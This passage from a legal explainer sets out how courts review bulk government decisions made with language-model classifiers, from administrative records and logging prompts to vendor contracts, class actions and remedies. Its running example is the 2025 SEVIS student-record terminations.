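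Correcting errors through appeals also takes more staff time than catching them beforehand. If each of the 450 hearings took four hours of staff time, the agency would spend 1,800 hours correcting 225 mistakes, or eight hours per mistake. Reading every flagged file before sending any letters takes about one hour per mistake. Hearings are still needed after a sound first decision, because readers make mistakes too and some evidence exists only in the owner's memory. But an agency that relies on appeals to correct a careless run will leave most of the damage in place, and the people left with losses will tend to be those least able to complain.

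An agency can use each appeal to check whether the same mistake affects other files. For example, the first successful appeal among the 1,000 flagged files of scanned handwriting may show that the model misread an inspector's note. If the agency corrects only that file, 699 other households with wrong flags still lose their payments. Reading the remaining 999 files would take 333 hours.

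## Keeping the record and defending the decision in court

A household that loses its appeal can sue, and the judge will decide largely from what the agency had in its files when it stopped the payments. An agency that kept only a column of labels will have trouble defending even its correct decisions. Immigration officials had this problem in 2025, when they terminated thousands of foreign students' records after a computer matched the students' names with a police database. The matching did not use a language model, but this one procedure produced thousands of adverse decisions within weeks, and the resulting lawsuits show how judges treat bulk determinations with thin records.

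### Screening 1.3 million students

The government tracks foreign students in SEVIS, an online system where universities report enrolment and ICE can mark a record "terminated". According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, the Department of Homeland Security began comparing student records with the National Crime Information Center database in mid-March 2025. Most of the detail comes from a hearing on 29 April in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior department official.

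Watson testified that 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names through the database in batches over two or three weeks. The search returned more than 16,000 hits. After checking whether the paired records concerned the same person, staff sent the remaining names, just over 6,400, to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas and found that the others had already expired. An expired visa doesn't make a student's stay unlawful, because a visa only lets its holder travel to the country.

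A hit did not mean a conviction either, because the police database includes missing persons and people whom prosecutors never charged. Watson said that staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome, but the emails show that the last step was quick. At 4:58 p.m. on 1 April he sent the State Department a list of 735 students. The department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, asking Homeland Security to terminate the records of those without a valid visa. Fifteen minutes later a division chief told staff to terminate everyone on the list. One of the 735 was Akshar Patel, whose entry was a reckless-driving case marked as dismissed.

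Staff called the programme the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. Reyes asked where she could find it, and Watson answered that it was not in writing. She also asked about the reason entered on Patel's record, "failure to maintain status". The government's lawyer conceded that this was not the right description. He didn't know who had picked it from the drop-down menu and guessed that it could have been a contractor or a junior employee.

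### What a judge reviews

The basic rule comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The secretary of transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without explaining why no other route would do, although Congress had allowed such roads only when there was no feasible and prudent alternative. In court the government relied on affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court found these inadequate and sent the case back for review of the full administrative record before the secretary when he decided. If that record did not disclose his reasons, the trial judge could require the officials involved to testify. The secretary eventually reconsidered, and the government never built the road through the park.

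*Overton Park* limits the protection that the 1941 *Morgan* decision gives officials. Officials who leave written findings rarely have to answer questions about their thinking, but they may have to testify about it if they leave none. Judges have more freedom to hear witnesses early in a case, as Reyes did, but a few pages of documentation would have answered most of her questions.

The whole record includes material that officials considered indirectly, so it covers the prompt and labels behind a list of 412 letters even if the director who signed the letters never saw the prompt or the labels. The humanities endowment left its prompt and shared spreadsheet out of the record, and the omission helped the recipients obtain thousands more documents.

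Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their duty properly, and that the record they certify is complete, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. A van service that merely suspects a model wrote the rationale in its case would probably not overcome this presumption. It would need concrete evidence, such as an inventory entry that describes the tool, or identical odd phrases in several recipients' files.

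Judges have lately been less willing to make that assumption. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents the conduct since January 2025 that has led courts to withhold the presumption. In the students' cases, for example, the government's lawyers told judges that terminating a SEVIS record left a student lawfully present, while Homeland Security's website instructed students whose records had been terminated to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. Most judges will probably still give the benefit of the doubt to an agency with a careful record, but it would be unwise to rely on that to fill gaps.

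### What to save from each run

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate documentation of their decisions, but it doesn't mention prompts or model versions. The list below is based on what a judge would have to check in a suit over the home-repair run.

| What to save | What a judge could not check without it |
|---|---|
| The dated codebook, with the name of the official who approved it | Whether someone with authority chose the test before seeing the results |
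| The exact prompt, and every earlier version that staff tried | Whether staff reworded it until it gave the answer they wanted |
| The model's name, dated version and settings, and the time of the run | Whether the agency ran the system it had tested |
| The text that the model received for each file | Whether a page was missing |
| Each raw output, before anyone edited it | Whether a reason came from the model or from an official |
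| Every change that a person made, with the name, time and reason | Whether the review was real |
| The validation sample, the human answers and all results, including bad ones | Whether the agency knew its error rate |
| The approval of the run and of each letter | Who decided |

Saving all this costs very little. At 100 words each, the outputs for 50,000 households would take up about 30 megabytes. The agency should keep everything for at least six years, the usual time limit for suing the federal government.

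An agency can't count on rerunning the model later to reproduce a decision. Identical prompts sometimes give different labels, and vendors withdraw models or change them without renaming them. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and ended their access that July. The students' lawsuits took much longer. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate in Texas, lost her record on 4 April 2025 and won her case on 18 March 2026. Manoj Mashatti, a data engineer, waited from April 2025 until July 2026. The model might be gone by the time a judge asks why a household got a "No".

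That does not necessarily defeat the agency's case, because the court reviews what the agency considered and has no reason to demand that a second run agree with the first. But the agency has to run any test that needs the model, such as deleting the cited evidence to see whether the label changes, while the model is still available. An agency could also use an open-weight model, which it can download and store, though such a model may be less capable than the best commercial ones. Public chat pages are the worst choice because the vendor may add instructions that the user never sees and may switch the model at any time.

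Logs alone don't make a reasoned decision. A post on federal contract awards in *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that under time pressure, AI meant to support a decision can end up replacing it. The record then contains conclusions without a documented analysis. The home-repair agency could save every item in the table and still lose in court if the review entries were blank.

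### What the agency may withhold

Agencies can keep some internal documents from challengers. The deliberative process privilege covers opinions and recommendations that staff exchange before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that such documents ordinarily don't belong in the administrative record, and that the agency doesn't have to list them unless the challenger shows bad faith or improper behaviour. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in 2023.

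An agency might therefore claim that a label is only a recommendation and a generated rationale only a draft. The claim is reasonable if a reviewer read the file, rejected the model's reason and wrote a different one. It is weak if the label went straight into a letter, because nobody deliberated afterward and the label was in effect the decision. The privilege also doesn't normally protect facts, or a reason that the agency has adopted as its own, so the codebook and the final prompt, which contain the rule the agency applied, should go into the record. An email in which two grants officers argue about whether to count trips or people could stay private.

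A privilege claim is harder to sustain when the government's conduct looks suspicious, as the humanities endowment found when a judge ordered it to hand over 96 withheld documents. Even modest redactions can irritate a court. In *Patel*, the government redacted the name of the division chief who ordered the terminations, citing employee privacy. Reyes asked for the name during the hearing and got it.

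### What the vendor has to disclose

An agency can only produce the records it has, and its contract with the vendor may leave it with little. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform trace the problem to Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases, in *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment, June 2026). Part 12 grew out of a 1994 law that told agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where they could. Sellers don't have to give the government wider rights than other customers get, so an agency that buys a model this way generally can't force the vendor to disclose its training data, internal parameters or audit logs.

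Goodwin and Salem argue that later fixes don't address the problem. Budget office memoranda, including the current M-25-22 on buying AI, instruct agencies and bind a vendor only if its contract includes their terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026 that would cover AI that contractors supply or use in their work, according to JD Supra (2026). Technology companies objected that it threatened their intellectual property. In June the agency published another draft, on protecting data in language models, with *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until 3 August. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to negotiate terms individually under Part 15 instead, though they accept that this is slower.

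They mainly argue that agencies generally can't buy a model under Part 12, use it to make rules and still follow the APA. Like The Regulatory Review's essay, they raise concerns about improper factors in the training data. Those concerns have some force for a regulation that a model helped to draft, but they go too far for bulk labels. Even with all the training data, nobody could trace one household's "No" back to a forum post. The agency can, however, save the prompt, the file and the label, and measure the errors without the vendor's help.

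The most important contract terms for a bulk run require less than full disclosure. The agency needs a dated version that won't change during the run, notice before the vendor withdraws it, and permission to give a court any logs that exist. A vendor that refuses that permission is a poor choice for any decision that people can challenge.

### From a flag to final agency action

The government tried to stop the students' lawsuits before they reached the merits by arguing that terminating a student's record was not final agency action. Watson had called termination a "red flag" that prompted a check on whether the student was complying with the visa. Reyes pointed out that the department could have written to the universities instead. In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan held that the decision was finished when ICE changed the record and that legal consequences followed, including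 loss of permission to work. She noted that every court to consider the question had agreed. Judge Richard Leon also rejected the government's argument in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026).

The same should hold for a classifier's flag. If the flag stops a payment or cancels a work permit, the agency can't avoid judicial review by calling it a lead for further inquiry.

The government's other early defence was that it had already fixed the problem. It reactivated the records on 25 April 2025, and the next day it issued a policy that let ICE terminate a record once the State Department had revoked the visa, according to AIP. When the government stops its conduct after being sued, courts dismiss the case only if it is absolutely clear that the conduct won't recur. Sooknanan found that the new policy put no real limit on terminations. Each student's SEVIS history also showed the termination, because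 staff cannot delete entries. The revoked visas remained revoked, so a student who went home to visit a sick relative would need a new one to come back. Leon noted that courts in several states had rejected the same defence.

The cases were easy on the merits because, under the regulation, criminal activity ends a student's status only on conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than one year. Bushireddy's case rested on a shoplifting charge, which was marked "DISMISSED" in the spreadsheet that ICE relied on. The administrative record consisted of a few emails and several pages of that spreadsheet, with redactions, and nothing in it explained how a dismissed charge amounted to a violation of status. Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process* (2026) reported that a South Dakota court reached the same result in June 2026 for a postdoctoral researcher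 with a dismissed drink-driving charge.

The computer matching seems to have worked well. When the government rechecked the identities, it found 23 false matches, or about 0.4 percent of the 6,400 names. The terminations failed because officials had checked whether a student appeared in a police database, when the regulation concerns convictions. Using a language model would not in itself have prevented that mistake, though a competent one given the regulation and the spreadsheet might well have caught it.

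### One suit for thousands of people

Bushireddy and Mashatti won relief only for themselves. About 5,500 students had lost their records by early May 2025, while the responsible office had started roughly six terminations in all of 2024. Sooknanan observed that only those who could afford a lawsuit had brought one. Bulk decisions therefore raise the question of whether one judgment can protect everyone affected.

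Judge Jeffrey White of the Northern District of California thought so. In May 2025 he barred the government from undoing the restoration of student records anywhere in the country, describing the terminations as "a uniform policy that uniformly wreaked havoc", according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025). Five weeks later, in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the lawsuit.

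The government asked White to suspend the order's nationwide scope and several of its terms. In August he loosened its limits on arresting and transferring students but kept the order nationwide. His ruling in *Doe v. Trump* (2025) based the nationwide scope on the APA, which lets courts postpone an agency action during a lawsuit and set it aside at the end. The Supreme Court had expressly left open whether setting aside an agency action can benefit everyone. A modified order that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) issued that November still covered students nationwide.

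Other judges have kept using this power. In June 2026 a Rhode Island court set aside four policies that had frozen immigration applications, and Mitropoulos and Richard (2026), in *Rhode Island Federal Court Vacates USCIS Immigration Benefit Freeze Policies*, expected the ruling to release stalled cases well beyond the plaintiffs' own. A policy that has been set aside no longer applies to anyone, so it makes little sense to ask whom the order covers. The government argues that this has the same effect as a universal injunction. Until the Supreme Court decides, a challenger to a bulk run would be wise to ask for class treatment too.

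A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position and binds all of them to the result. After *CASA*, the citizenship plaintiffs filed a class complaint within hours, and by 7 August 2025 they had a certified class and a new injunction covering it, as the judge recounts in *CASA v. Trump* (2026). In March 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit limited a nationwide class order on immigration detention to part of California, according to NTD's *US Appeals Court Blocks Judge's Rulings Against Trump Immigration Detention Policy* (2026).

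A classifier run suits class treatment better than most government decisions because the agency used the same prompt for every household and sent them all the same letter. All 6,750 households share the legal question of whether the agency could stop payments based on an unchecked label, while facts such as whether an owner spent the spring in Tampa have to be decided individually. So a class could win a new decision for every household, but each would still have to show that it qualifies.

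Plaintiffs may also be able to challenge a policy in court when they couldn't challenge an individual decision made under it. Courts generally can't review the revocation of one person's visa. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* reported that in March 2026 a Massachusetts judge, Patti Saris, let a group of plaintiffs proceed against the alleged policy of revoking visas because of database hits.

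### Grants and the Court of Federal Claims

Grant recipients face an obstacle that the students did not, because the Tucker Act sends contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. In April 2025, the Supreme Court's order in *Department of Education v. California* suspended a ruling that had in effect restored teacher-training grants, because the dispute was probably about contracts. Its August order on the NIH grants let a trial judge rule on the agency's directives but not restore the money. The Court issued both as emergency orders, without full briefing.

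In 2026, appeals courts were working out which remedies remained. In March the First Circuit found the government-wide funding pause of 2025 arbitrary and capricious, but held that the trial judge couldn't order the government to pay the states what it had withheld. Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) noted that the claims court may not be able to remedy the harm either. Venable's *First Circuit Allows Broad APA Relief Against Federal Funding Freeze* (2026) reports that on 7 August the First Circuit ruled that agencies had probably broken the law by freezing whole categories of awards under two infrastructure and climate laws, but again refused to allow orders to pay.

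Grantees did better in the D.C. Circuit. In September 2025 a divided panel had sent a dispute over a $20 billion clean-energy fund to the claims court. The full court reheard the case and ruled for the nonprofits on 4 August 2026, but put its decision on hold for several days so that the government could go to the Supreme Court (Phillis 2026, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*). The ruling may not help ordinary recipients much, because that programme's money was already in accounts at Citibank, whereas the van services would be asking for payments from the Treasury.

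Trial judges are applying the same line. In *Arizona v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the agency had ended grants and taken back 93 percent of the funds. The judge dismissed the APA claims as contractual, though the plaintiffs could start again in the claims court. An Illinois judge also sent a dispute over education grants there but thought the free-speech claims could probably stay, according to Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight*. A recipient who argues only that nobody read its file may therefore be unable to stay in an ordinary court, unlike one who alleges discrimination against its views.

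The dialysis van service could ask a district court to set aside the prompt as an unlawful policy. That might stop the agency from using the prompt again but might not restore the money. Or the service could sue for the money in the claims court, which does not conduct general APA review and might decide that the grant wasn't a contract. It can't safely do both at once, because a federal statute bars the claims court from hearing a claim while a suit on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere.

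The home-repair households are probably better off, since their payments come from a statute, not a negotiated award. In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), the Supreme Court let a state sue in district court over the refusal of Medicaid money, reasoning that an order to pay what a statute requires is not an award of damages.

### What a judge can order

The normal remedy is to set the decision aside, which puts people back where they were. Sooknanan did this for Bushireddy and also barred the government from terminating her record again for any reason outside the statutes and regulations. Sooknanan could not restore the visa, because courts can't review the State Department's decision to revoke it. Someone who wins against one agency may find that another has already acted on the same flag.

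A judge can also send a decision back and leave it in force while the agency tries again. Under the usual test, from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the court weighs how serious the agency's error is, including whether the agency can probably justify the same result, against the disruption of undoing the decision. In that case, the commission had not adequately explained how it divided its annual fees among licence holders. The D.C. Circuit left the fees in place because a good explanation seemed possible and refunds would have been disruptive.

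In the home-repair run, the test depends on what the agency did before it sent the letters. If officers had read all 6,750 files and the only problem was that the letters were too vague, a judge might leave the cut-offs in force for a month while the agency rewrote them. If nobody had read the files, the agency couldn't justify the third of its decisions that were wrong, however well it rewrote the letters. Restoring every payment would cost $1.35 million a month. Leaving the decisions in force would cost the 2,250 eligible households $450,000 a month between them, and they are less able to wait than the agency is.

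None of this compensates people for harm they suffered in the meantime, such as a contractor's penalty or a lost job. Michigan's false fraud findings did lead to compensation. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that claimants whose money the agency had seized without due process could sue the state for damages under the Michigan constitution. The state settled the lawsuit, which began in 2015, for $20 million.

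Federal law offers much less. The APA allows only relief "other than money damages", and the Supreme Court has almost stopped letting people sue federal officials personally for constitutional violations. The Privacy Act permits a suit when an agency keeps inaccurate records about someone and uses them to deny a benefit. But to win damages, the person has to prove a financial loss and that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and courts are reluctant to treat a disputed judgment as a factual error. A household might succeed if the agency had measured its precision at 67 percent and sent every letter anyway. The students couldn't use the Act, because it covers only citizens, permanent residents and some other foreigners, who don't include Indian nationals like Bushireddy and Mashatti.
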